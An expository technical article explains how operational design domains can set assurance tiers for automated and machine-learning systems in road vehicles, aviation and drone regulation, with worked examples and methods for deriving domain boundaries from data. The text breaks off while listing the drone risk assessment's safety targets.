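# Tiering AI systems by operational design domain for assurance

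## What an operational design domain is and how it can set an assurance tier

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions a system is designed to handle. The term comes from automated driving, where a vehicle may drive well on a dry motorway but badly on a snowy lane. Aviation regulators have since adopted it for software that learns from data. ODDs matter to regulators because a developer can at best show that such a system works in a stated set of conditions. Regulators can then use those conditions to help decide how much evidence the developer must produce and where the approval applies.

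The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle that works only inside a defined military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. An ODD this short leaves a lot open. A thunderstorm at noon falls inside it because it has no condition about rain.

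Systems other than vehicles can also have an ODD. One use case in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning is a system that looks for damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermographic images during aircraft maintenance. An ODD for an ultrasonic version might cover carbon-fibre panels between 2 and 8 mm thick, scanned with one model of probe after a technician has stripped the paint (the values are invented). A technician who scans a 12 mm panel is using the system outside its ODD, as is a dispatcher who sends the military vehicle onto a public road.

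The manufacturer writes the ODD. According to the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020), an outside party cannot determine a vehicle's complete ODD by testing the vehicle, because the ODD reflects the manufacturer's design choices, business plans and risk tolerance as well as technical limits. A regulator who relies on ODDs therefore starts from the manufacturer's own declaration.

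### Assurance and learned components

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. The evidence consists of test results, analyses, independent reviews and records. Because these take time and money to produce, regulators sort systems into assurance tiers, which set how much evidence a system must provide and how rigorous it must be. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, calls this principle proportionality, which means that the effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. For instance, if people fully and independently verify everything an AI tool produces, the tool itself may need no qualification.

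A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. With conventional software, engineers break a safety requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to a piece of code that a reviewer can inspect. Training produces a large collection of numerical weights, which a reviewer cannot match to requirements in the same way. EASA's "learning assurance" therefore shifts much of the scrutiny to the data and the learning process, and calls for evidence that the model performs adequately on data not used in training. Whether the data are complete and representative depends on the operating conditions they are meant to cover. The ODD defines those conditions, so for a learned component it also serves as a specification for the training and test data.

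### Design intent, place of deployment and parts of a system

The conditions a vehicle is designed for may differ from those in which it is deployed. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study of low-speed automated vehicles commissioned by the British Department for Transport, therefore separates the ODD, which records the design intent, from a "target operating domain", which records the actual deployment conditions. The target operating domain must name the actual route or geofenced area. The ODD may also name one, or it may stay generic so that one design suits many places. The study adds a "current operating domain" for the conditions a vehicle encounters at a given moment. These conditions determine whether anyone gets hurt, and they may lie outside both of the other domains.

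HORIBA MIRA insists on a named place because some hazards are specific to a particular street. One person whom the study's team consulted gave the example of a route that passes an eye hospital. HORIBA MIRA would therefore not let a developer test in Greenwich and Coventry and then win approval for a route in Milton Keynes that the vehicle had never driven. A significant minority of the people consulted objected that an ODD would be enough, since SAE's definition already allows geographical limits, and some wanted to "approve once, deploy anywhere" for economic reasons. They are right that an ODD can include a street map. A separate term for the named place is most useful where the manufacturer and the operator are different firms, because HORIBA MIRA asks each of them for its own safety case, and the operator can take responsibility for a route that the manufacturer never saw. NIST, the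 American standards institute, has proposed a related "operating envelope specification" with nominal and actual forms, but HORIBA MIRA found its terms too unsettled to adopt.

EASA asks for an operational domain for the whole AI-based system and a separate ODD for the AI/ML constituent, which is the learned component together with the conventional processing immediately before and after it. Aviation engineers have long recorded the conditions in which a product must work, but EASA considers those records too coarse to guide the choice of training data. The constituent's ODD refines them by listing operating parameters, the range of each, how the values are distributed within the range, and any dependence of one parameter on another. For a camera system that helps pilots land, "daylight approaches" in the operational domain might become ranges of sun angle and image contrast in the ODD.

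*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes deriving an ODD from the operational domain as a form of allocation, in which engineers pass the operational domain down through the layers of the system to obtain an ODD for each layer. It notes that aviation engineers understand this step less well than the corresponding step in conventional development. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner et al. (2026) found that developers had no further guidance on how to define either domain, and proposed a tabular language for both.

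The automotive and aviation industries thus use "ODD" to mean different things. SAE's ODD applies to a whole driving feature and is closer to EASA's operational domain than to EASA's ODD. A vehicle can be inside its ODD in SAE's sense while its camera network is outside its ODD in EASA's sense, for example when low sun on a permitted road produces images unlike any the developer planned for.

### Four grounds for a tier

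Operating conditions are one basis for sorting AI systems, but regulators more often begin with severity of harm, which is how bad the consequences would be if the system failed. In aviation, a failure condition can be catastrophic, hazardous, major or minor, and engineers assign a more demanding assurance level to equipment that contributes to more severe conditions.

Tiers based on autonomy measure how much of a task, and of the responsibility for catching errors, has passed from a person to the machine. Examples include SAE's levels of driving automation and EASA's AI levels, which run from assistance to advanced automation. These tiers describe the role the design assigns, not what people do in practice. For example, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

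Capability measures what a system can do, including things that nobody deployed it to do. Developers of general-purpose AI models tier by capability when they test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and add safeguards if it could. The result applies to the model wherever people use it. Tiering by operating conditions is nearly the opposite, because it depends on how difficult and how exposed the surroundings are. It can put a drone over an empty field and an identical drone over a crowded square in different tiers.

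The drone example also shows that the grounds overlap, since a crowd makes a crash more severe as well as the setting more exposed. Autonomy and operating conditions are easier to separate. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run for decades at Level 4, the second-highest level of automation. Barriers keep other traffic away, and their route is fixed. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, depends more on a human standby but faces a much harder technical problem. A regulator who set evidence requirements by autonomy alone would require more evidence for the shuttle than for the Level 3 feature.

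### Three uses of an ODD

An ODD can be an input to the tier calculation. Drone regulators use it this way in the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), where the flight location helps determine how much assurance the operator must provide. If the operator moves the flight to a less populated area, the required tier may fall even though the aircraft is the same.

An ODD can also set the conditions under which an approval holds, in which case it need not affect how much evidence is required. A regulator might set the tier by severity and then approve the system only for the declared conditions. Even strong evidence would then not support using the system outside them. EASA's 2026 paper describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". HORIBA MIRA's proposal ties the boundary to a geographic location.

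SAE's levels make the ODD part of the level. Within a limited ODD, a Level 4 system performs the entire driving task and, if something goes wrong, brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (a safe state such as a controlled stop) without human help. A Level 5 system does the same without the ODD restriction. The human role is the same at both levels, so only the ODD separates them. SAE International acknowledges that the division of labour between human and machine is in principle independent of the conditions in which it applies, and that the standard "collapses" the two axes into one scale for simplicity. A full description of a Level 4 feature also has to give its ODD, because "Level 4" covers both a parking function and a city taxi.

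The domain of Level 5 is also limited, although ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) calls it "unlimited". SAE International requires a Level 5 vehicle to drive anywhere in its region of the world, on any road and in any weather that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage, so it may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm. The limit depends on human ability rather than on the manufacturer's list, as it does at Level 4.

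These levels are not assurance tiers. They require no evidence, and *J3016* disclaims any judgement of how well a system performs. A manufacturer can correctly label a vehicle Level 4 based on what it designed the vehicle to do, before anyone has shown that the vehicle does it safely.

### The two assumptions

Whichever use a regulator makes of an ODD, the method rests on two assumptions. The encountered conditions must stay inside the ODD, and the ODD must lie inside the region of acceptable performance, meaning the conditions in which the system in fact fails no more often than its target allows. If E stands for the encountered conditions, D for the ODD and R for that region, the method needs

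E ⊆ D ⊆ R.

The regulator can then learn something about E from evidence gathered across D. If E extends beyond D, the system is operating where nobody has tested it. If D extends beyond R, the operator can meet every condition of the approval and still run an unsafe system.

*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, uses much the same structure to set out what a developer has to demonstrate. The vehicle must operate safely within the defined conditions, detect when those conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by achieving a minimal risk condition.

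Keeping E inside D is partly an engineering task, and some boundaries are easy to enforce. In a published description of its system, the robotaxi company Waymo told HORIBA MIRA's readers that its software will not plan a route outside the approved area. Weather limits are harder to enforce, because a vehicle that enters a snowstorm has already met conditions outside its ODD by the time it begins to stop. SAE International allows a feature that needs visible lane markings to continue across a short faded stretch, using a digital map or the vehicle ahead, and to ask for human help only if the markings stay hidden. In practice, this assumes that departures will be brief and that the system will detect them in time.

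That D lies inside R is a claim about failure rates. EASA defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its function without failure for a specified period "under specified conditions", so a failure rate means little until someone has named the conditions. Let f(c) be the rate in condition c and τ the highest rate that the target permits. The region of acceptable performance is then

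R(τ) = {c : f(c) ≤ τ},

and it shrinks as the target becomes stricter.

As an invented example, suppose the vehicle on the military base has 1 dangerous failure per million kilometres in dry weather, 5 in light rain and 50 in heavy rain. If the target is at most 10 per million kilometres, the region includes dry weather and light rain, but if it is at most 2, the region includes only dry weather. The ODD from the SAE example doesn't mention rain, so it allows heavy rain and fails under either target. If the manufacturer adds "no heavy rain", the ODD passes under the target of 10 but still fails under the target of 2 because it allows light rain.

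An average failure rate can hide a high rate in one condition. A vehicle might have 1 failure per million kilometres in dry weather and 5 in light rain, against a target of at most 2. If it drives 90% of its distance in dry weather and 10% in light rain, its overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which meets the target even though the rate in light rain is well above it. In a wetter year, with 30% of the distance in light rain, the overall rate rises to 2.2 and the vehicle misses the target. A regulator has to specify whether the target applies to each condition or to the average over the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in use.

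Engineering also doesn't settle what τ should be. HORIBA MIRA recommends against one universal number for acceptable risk and would have developers justify the risk of each deployment, perhaps by comparison with an average driver or a "competent and careful" one. The careful driver presumably crashes less, so a developer who accepts that comparison may have to declare a smaller ODD. It is also difficult to show that the system meets the target throughout the ODD. Stefani et al. (2026) point out that EASA expects applicants to demonstrate that an ODD is complete, but an ODD is often little more than a list. They see a fundamental engineering gap between writing the list and proving that the evidence covers it.

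When the evidence falls short, Hawkins proposes restricting the conditions further. This makes one assumption easier to support but the other harder. If the manufacturer excludes all rain from the military vehicle's ODD, it no longer has to prove anything about wet roads. But the vehicle must now detect when rain starts and stop safely, which it may have to do several times on a showery day.

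## Writing down the operating conditions, by expert judgement and from data

Defining rain for an ODD is harder than deciding to exclude it. Someone has to settle whether drizzle, spray from a lorry, or a road still wet an hour after a shower counts as rain, and the engineers, the regulator and the test software must all apply the same definition. Traditionally, experts write down the operating conditions at the start of development. Some researchers instead collect records of real operation and compute a boundary around them.

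### Standard lists of conditions

Experts who write a road ODD can start from a published list of driving conditions. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, published a framework in 2018, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) issued a taxonomy, PAS 1883, in 2020. According to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025), PAS 1883 informed the 2023 international standard ISO 34503. BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to that standard, adding examples and removing the parts that ISO superseded. It helps to give the year when citing PAS 1883, because only the 2020 edition is a specification in its own right.

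ISO arranges the conditions in a hierarchy with three main branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and temporary structures. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, lighting and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each branch divides further until it reaches conditions an engineer can measure, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour. China's national standard, GB/T 45312-2025, adds the state of the driver and of the vehicle, so a failed sensor could take a vehicle outside its permitted conditions even on a clear, dry road.

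Lists like these are hard to use in software. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, point out that the NHTSA framework and ISO 34503 rely on natural language and offer no standard way to pass an ODD from one program to another. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers that standardises data formats for vehicle testing, published a concept for such a format, OpenODD (ASAM, 2022), and released version 1.0.0 as a standard three years later (ASAM, 2025). A developer can write an OpenODD file as a spreadsheet, in the data format YAML or in the language that test engineers already use for simulated scenarios, and can translate between these forms. The standard also includes models of the planned place of deployment and of current conditions, both of which HORIBA MIRA distinguishes from the ODD.

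### Ranges and joint constraints

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their permitted ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain one another. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed. (ASAM uses "ontology" for the vocabulary from which an ODD takes its attributes.) Experts can often take a range from a data sheet or a standard, but interactions between parameters are much harder to foresee, especially when they depend on something as complex as weather.

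Take an invented delivery vehicle with three parameters: speed v in km/h, visibility s in metres and rainfall r in mm/h. Its taxonomy might be

0 ≤ v ≤ 60, s ≥ 100, 0 ≤ r ≤ 10.

Wet roads lengthen braking distances, so the engineers add a joint constraint: when rainfall exceeds 5 mm/h, the vehicle may drive at no more than 30 km/h. The whole ODD is then a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of any given situation:

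D(v, s, r) = (0 ≤ v ≤ 60) and (s ≥ 100) and (0 ≤ r ≤ 10) and (r ≤ 5 or v ≤ 30).

At 50 km/h, with 200 m of visibility and 8 mm/h of rain, each value is within its own range, but D is false because the vehicle is driving too fast for the rain.

A table of ranges cannot express that last condition. The tabular language of Werner et al. has one row per attribute and marks each as included or excluded. Every included value must work in combination with every other included value. They acknowledge that their format cannot state conditions that involve several parameters or change over time. For the delivery vehicle, the ranges alone describe a rectangle 60 km/h wide and 10 mm/h high, and the joint constraint removes a quarter of it. A developer who has only the table must either include that quarter in the declared domain or cut back one of the ranges. Capping rain at 5 mm/h or speed at 30 km/h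 would be safe, but either cap gives up a third of the conditions in which the vehicle could drive.

ISO's requirements for an ODD format include conditional expressions. ASAM's concept paper shows a possible syntax for them, in which a developer marks one condition as unsuitable whenever another holds. The paper also proposes rules that turn measurements into named conditions. For example, "heavy rain" might mean more than 5 mm/h with droplets more than 1 mm across, so that two test engineers with the same readings classify the rain the same way.

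Once an ODD has a logical form, software can check it for contradictions. Werner et al. suggest translating their tables into a formal language for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. Suppose a second engineer, worried about traffic piling up behind the delivery vehicle, adds a minimum speed of 40 km/h whenever rainfall exceeds 5 mm/h. The solver would find that the vehicle now has no permitted speed in heavy rain, but it could not detect that the ODD also needs a condition about ice.

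### Conditions that nobody listed

The delivery vehicle's ODD doesn't mention ice, so whether the vehicle may drive on an icy road depends on how people read the omission. In permissive mode, everything the ODD does not exclude is inside it, so the vehicle may drive on ice. In restrictive mode, only what the ODD includes is inside it, so the vehicle may not. ASAM gives the example of a blank ODD, which permits every condition in the vocabulary in permissive mode and none in restrictive mode. The noon thunderstorm is inside the ODD of SAE's military vehicle only if the reader assumes permissive mode.

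In permissive mode, a hazard the developer forgets becomes part of the ODD, which can then extend beyond the conditions in which the system performs acceptably. In ASAM's example, a developer who leaves lane width unspecified declares the vehicle fit for lanes 1.5 m wide, which are too narrow for most vehicles. Restrictive mode instead excludes harmless conditions that the developer forgets to list. The delivery vehicle could never move if its ODD were read strictly, because the ODD includes no roads, daylight or pedestrians.

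Restrictive mode is probably the better choice for a regulator. If the developer forgets a condition, the vehicle loses some working time, but the approval does not cover anything untested. The drawback is that the list of conditions becomes very long. Werner et al. follow ISO 34503 in using a convention between the two modes, in which developers assume that an unlisted attribute has no effect on the system and must then validate that assumption. This is effectively permissive mode with a validation requirement, and its value depends on whether developers do the validation.

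Neither mode covers a condition that is missing from the vocabulary. PAS 1883 notes, and ASAM repeats, that a list of ODD attributes can never be exhaustive. ASAM therefore uses relative completeness instead, which means the developer must place every attribute of a chosen vocabulary either inside or outside the ODD. If the vocabulary has no entry for volcanic ash, an ODD can pass this test without specifying whether ash is inside or outside it.

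### From a concept of operations to an ODD

Vocabularies for road vehicles are of limited use for other systems, whose designers may have to work out the relevant conditions from scratch. Werner et al., at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describe a procedure for doing this in aviation. Experts begin with a concept of operations, a plain description of the users, their tasks and typical scenarios, including some in which conditions exceed what the system can handle. They derive the operational domain of the whole system from the scenarios, and revise the two documents until they are consistent. They then break the system down into functions and mark those that machine learning will perform. They write an ODD for each learned component only after this step. They keep the conditions that are relevant to its function, restate them in terms of the data it will receive, and add the characteristics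 of the sensors. The finished ODD helps determine which inputs the model should have.

Werner et al. applied the procedure to PYCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. Its operational domain includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and speeds up to 600 knots, and excludes all adverse weather. The system has two learned components: VCAS, which advises on climbing and descending, and HCAS, which advises on turning. Only the difference in height between the two aircraft affects VCAS's advice, so the experts replaced altitude with relative altitude. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so the difference can change by up to 10,000 feet over the 60 seconds that the ODD covers. The permitted relative altitude therefore runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

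That range follows from the operational domain by simple arithmetic, but other entries are assumptions. The ODD lists the pilot's reaction time as 0 seconds and the GPS error as none. Earlier research on the system made the same assumption about reaction time, and GPS is usually accurate. But no human pilot reacts instantly, so if a regulator took the ODD literally, every flight with a human pilot would lie outside it. A certified product would need a realistic range of reaction times, and it would have to be trained on data that teaches it to warn pilots earlier.

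Werner et al. could fill in the distributions that EASA requires only for constants, because the others depend on data that developers collect later. They judged that the procedure fully met eight of the 11 EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three. They also compared their ODD for HCAS, which has 16 attributes, with a six-attribute ODD that a research consortium, MLEAP, had written for the same task. The MLEAP ODD does not specify the type of aircraft, so the training data could include helicopters even if the designers intended only aeroplanes. It also omits how fast the aircraft can turn, which affects the best advice to give.

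### Templates and micro-ODDs

An ODD changes often during development, and a manufacturer may need slightly different versions for different markets. Copying and editing long files by hand easily introduces mistakes. Skoglund and colleagues therefore use Pkl, a language that Apple created for configuring software. They write one template, which gives each attribute a type, a permitted range and usually a default value, and derive ODDs from it. In their example, lane width must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 m and defaults to 2.7 m. The direction of travel has no default, so the user must choose left or right. The speed limit on a lane may not exceed a global limit of 30. When they entered 31, Pkl did not generate the ODD and reported the line that caused the error.

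Such a check compares an ODD with its template, not with real operating conditions. If the template had wrongly allowed 60, Pkl would have accepted 31. Defaults carry a similar risk. Skoglund and colleagues' ODDs are restrictive, since every parameter needs a value, but a default can supply one that nobody has considered. They advise developers to set safety-critical parameters explicitly. By their own assessment, Pkl fully met five of their eight criteria. It did not fully meet those for tracing entries back to the standard, version control and comparing ODDs.

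Engineers can also divide an ODD into small cells, or micro-ODDs. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* describes this idea, which comes from the car industry. Each cell sets narrow bounds on the parameters that matter for safety, and engineers can tie it to its own validation tests. For the delivery vehicle, three bands of rainfall (0–1, 1–5 and 5–10 mm/h), two of speed (split at 30 km/h) and two of visibility (split at 300 m) make 12 cells. The joint constraint removes the two cells that combine heavy rain with high speed, leaving ten.

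Separate failure rates for the ten cells would keep a good average from hiding a high rate in heavy rain. If one cell misses the target, the manufacturer can drop it and keep the rest. Cells also avoid the limits of a table, because each is a simple block of ranges and together they can approximate a domain of almost any shape. But ten parameters with four bands each produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, and a developer will have test results for only a small fraction of them.

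### Sorting data against an ODD

Developers of a learned component need to know how each item of data relates to the ODD. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* sorts data into six categories and illustrates them with an aircraft taking off. The learned component should work at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and at altitudes from −1,300 feet, because some land lies below sea level, to 15,000 feet. But there are too few records of takeoffs below sea level, so the ODD of the model inside the component starts at 0 feet. In the table, the examples for edge cases, corner cases and outliers come from the paper, and the other three are invented.

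| Category | Meaning | Example for the takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the ODD | Mach 0.2 at 2,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
| Inlier | Faulty data that appear to lie inside | An altitude of 6,000 metres recorded as 6,000 feet |
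| Novelty | Data inside every listed range that would fall outside if the ODD had a parameter it needs | A takeoff with ice on the wings, when the ODD omits icing |

An operating point's category depends on whether the engineer is considering the model's ODD or the component's. A takeoff at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a legitimate corner case for the component around it, so the component must recognise the takeoff and handle it without the model.

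Novelties and inliers are the most troublesome, because comparing them with the listed ranges will not expose them. A novelty in a data set corresponds to the forgotten hazard of a permissive ODD. Conversely, a record that falls outside the ranges may belong in the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft, for example, often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so a record of one would look like an outlier. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they overlooked a requirement and the limit should be nearer Mach 0.5. Someone has to check the purpose of the system to find out which, because the record alone is not enough to decide.

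### Computing the boundary

Sorting data in this way requires an existing ODD. Christensen and colleagues, also at the DLR, instead compute the ODD from the data, but a regulator may not accept the result. Werner et al. found EASA's guidance unclear on whether developers may derive an ODD from collected data or only from requirements, and assumed the stricter reading.

Christensen and colleagues start with records that belong inside the ODD and, where available, records known to lie outside it. They set aside some of the inside records for later calibration and merge near-duplicates among the rest, so that a condition does not gain weight just because a sensor logged it often. The remaining inside records become anchor points.

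Each anchor point gives the conditions around it a score, the local affinity, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For one parameter, anchor xᵢ gives condition x the local affinity

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²).

This is a bell curve, or kernel, whose width σᵢ depends on the data. An anchor with close neighbours gets a wide kernel, which bridges the gaps between them. An isolated anchor gets a narrow one, so a single stray record adds little to the ODD. The overall affinity combines the scores of all N anchors:

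α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

The formula has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. One nearby anchor is enough for a high affinity, and several anchors at a moderate distance can together produce a high affinity.

Suppose a vehicle has only two anchors, recorded in rain of 2 and 4 mm/h. For anchors this far apart, the method's default rule gives each kernel a variance σ² of 1.02, or about 1. A rainfall of 3 mm/h is 1 mm/h from each anchor, so both local affinities are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and the overall affinity is 1 − 0.393 × 0.393 = 0.845. At 5 mm/h the local affinities are 0.011 and 0.607, which combine to 0.611. At 6 mm/h the overall affinity is 0.136. If the ODD includes everything with an affinity of at least 0.5, 3 and 5 mm/h are inside it and 6 mm/h is outside.

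Suppose the engineers know that 5 mm/h belongs outside, perhaps because the camera failed there. The method sets a maximum affinity for known outside points, say 0.1. It finds the outside point whose affinity exceeds this maximum by the most, and then the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, here the one at 4 mm/h. It multiplies that kernel's variance by a fixed factor below 1 and repeats the process until no known outside point exceeds the maximum. With a factor of one half, the affinity at 5 mm/h drops from 0.611 to 0.375, then to 0.145 and, at the third step, to 0.029. Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure ends after a finite number of steps.

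Shrinking a kernel also lowers the affinity of other nearby conditions. At 4.5 mm/h the affinity falls from 0.89 to 0.40, which puts that condition outside the ODD too. At 3 mm/h it falls from 0.845 to 0.614, which is still inside. An unsafe condition that nobody recorded does not lower any affinities, so experts must still supply the exclusions they know about.

The threshold of 0.5 in the example is arbitrary, but the method itself sets the threshold from the calibration records. The engineers first choose the maximum share of legitimate future conditions they are willing to reject. If they choose 10% and have 99 calibration records, they rank the records by affinity and use the tenth-lowest value as the threshold. A future record from the same source will then fall below the threshold with a probability of at most 10%. This guarantee does not cover the opposite error of admitting a condition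 that belongs outside.

### Gaps inside a convex hull

A much simpler boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. In two dimensions it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. But the hull also encloses any gaps in the data. Suppose the delivery vehicle has recorded every combination of speed and rain that its ODD permits. The records form an L shape because they include no high speeds in heavy rain. The hull cuts across the inner corner of the L and takes in half of the forbidden area. A speed of 40 km/h in rain of 7 mm/h would count as inside, although the vehicle has never driven in those conditions and its engineers have ruled them out.

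Christensen and colleagues measured this effect on two separate discs and on a curved band, using 1,000 anchors each. They divided the area shared by the true and computed regions by the total area the two cover, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. The kernel method scored 0.855 on the discs and 0.775 on the band, while the hull scored 0.488 and 0.338. On a ring, the kernel method scored 0.892 and the hull 0.898, but the hull had filled in the hole in the middle, while the kernel method's errors formed a thin fringe along the edges. A single overlap score can fail to show the kind of error that matters most for safety.

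### Tests against other methods and on aircraft data

The convex hull is a weak baseline. Christensen and colleagues also compared their method with several standard one-class methods, which learn the extent of a category from examples of that category alone. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for 1,000 anchors. This area measures how well a method ranks inside points above outside ones, with 1 being a perfect score.

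| Method | Half-plane | Two discs | Ring | Curved band | Five parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.817 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
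| Isolation forest | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.918 | 0.821 | 0.675 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.482 | 0.901 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of a few large bell curves, beat the kernel method in all five tests. Christensen and colleagues do not claim the best accuracy for their method, but argue that it suits certification because it gives the same result for the same data in any order, keeps affinities between 0 and 1, and enforces a limit at every known outside point. An assessor who wants to reproduce a manufacturer's boundary would value the first property. The differences in accuracy on the simple shapes are small enough that a developer could reasonably choose either method.

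With five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the kernel method accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain, because so many distant kernels added up. Calibrating the threshold largely solved this. In tests on the half-plane, the ring and the five-parameter domain, it kept false exclusions between 9.9% and 10.4%, against a budget of 10%, and rejected at least 93.6% of outside points. Kernel width also needs calibrating. With fixed widths, the computed region spread further beyond the true edge as the number of anchors grew, from about 1 unit to 3.4 in a domain 10 units across. When the widths were calibrated to the spacing of the data, the spread shrank to 0.1 units.

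In a test on aircraft data, Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 anchors for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, and drew a million test conditions for each. Both components have a known ODD, so the researchers could check every result. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD, whatever the threshold. But with a 10% budget for false exclusions, it accepted only 59% of the inside conditions for VCAS and 46% for HCAS. The budget applies to future records that resemble the old ones, but half of the test conditions were spread evenly across the parameter ranges and slightly beyond the limits, and many fell in parts of the ODD that no record covered.

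The high precision is less impressive than it looks, because both known ODDs are plain blocks of ranges without joint constraints, and finding joint constraints is the main reason to use data. A further experiment came closer to testing this. The researchers removed the VCAS records in which the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach, then checked how often each method wrongly accepted conditions from the removed region. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them, the kernel method 4.2%, and the kernel method given the removed records as known points outside the ODD 0.55%.

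The kernels also lack the special treatment that some quantities need. Headings of 179° and −179° differ by 2°, but the HCAS version treats them as 358° apart. It also uses the code numbers of previous advisories as if they were distances.

### Recorded conditions and safe conditions

An ODD derived from data shows which conditions have been recorded. If a fleet often drives in heavy rain and often nearly crashes in it, the rain records still become anchors like any others, and heavy rain ends up well inside the ODD. A calm but rare condition, such as an empty road at dawn on a public holiday, may end up outside even though the vehicle would handle it easily. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their ODD as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case. They have not tested the method on mislabelled records or on conditions that change between development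 and use.

Data from past operation help with only one of the method's two assumptions. A boundary around the conditions that a system has already met will probably contain most of those it meets next, as long as its use does not change, so E ⊆ D becomes easier to support. Showing that the system performs acceptably inside that boundary, D ⊆ R, requires evidence about failures, and the kernels contain none. Engineers can add some of that evidence by labelling recorded failures as known outside points, but deciding which failures count again takes expert judgement. They also choose the exclusion budget and the maximum affinity for outside points.

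Christensen and colleagues prove that their region converges on the true domain as the number of anchors grows. The proof assumes that the records are spread evenly across that domain, but real flights and journeys cluster around routine conditions. More data of the same kind would therefore sharpen the boundary around ordinary operation and add little at the rare extremes, where experts are also least certain.

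The two routes can still correct each other if engineers compare the resulting ODDs directly. Where the expert's ODD includes conditions that have no records, the developer must collect data or tighten a limit. Where records lie outside the expert's ODD, as with the cargo aircraft at Mach 0.5, either the operators are using the system in a way that nobody intended or the experts have missed a requirement. Christensen and colleagues use a less informative comparison, calling two ODDs similar if the system produces the same set of outputs across both. HCAS has only five possible outputs, so any two ODDs that trigger all five would pass this test, even if one were a fraction of the size of the other. They acknowledge that their definition does not account for how often each output occurs or how much it matters for safety.

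## How drone regulators calculate an assurance tier from the place of flight

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) sets a drone operation's assurance tier through a series of tables. The operator uses them to find the tier from the drone's size and speed, the number of people beneath it and the kind of airspace around it. The tier is called a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) and runs from I to VI, with higher levels requiring more evidence.

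The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators, set out version 2.5 of its risk assessment method in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union adopted this version in September 2025, through EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), as an accepted way for operators to meet their legal duty to assess risk. EASA's *Corrigendum to Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) renumbered the amendment from 3 to 4, so both numbers are in use.

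National authorities are moving to SORA 2.5 at their own pace. Norway accepted applications under version 2.0 until 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Its permits last two years, so some flights there may follow the old tables into 2028. Britain has its own edition, UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, which lets an operator rely on a drone configuration that already holds a "SAIL Mark" certificate.

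### The safety targets

European rules divide drone flights into an "open" category for low risks, a "certified" category for high ones and a "specific" category between them. SORA applies to the specific category. Its targets, as set out in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), protect people who have no part in the flight:

- On the ground, there should be fewer than one fatality per million flight hours.
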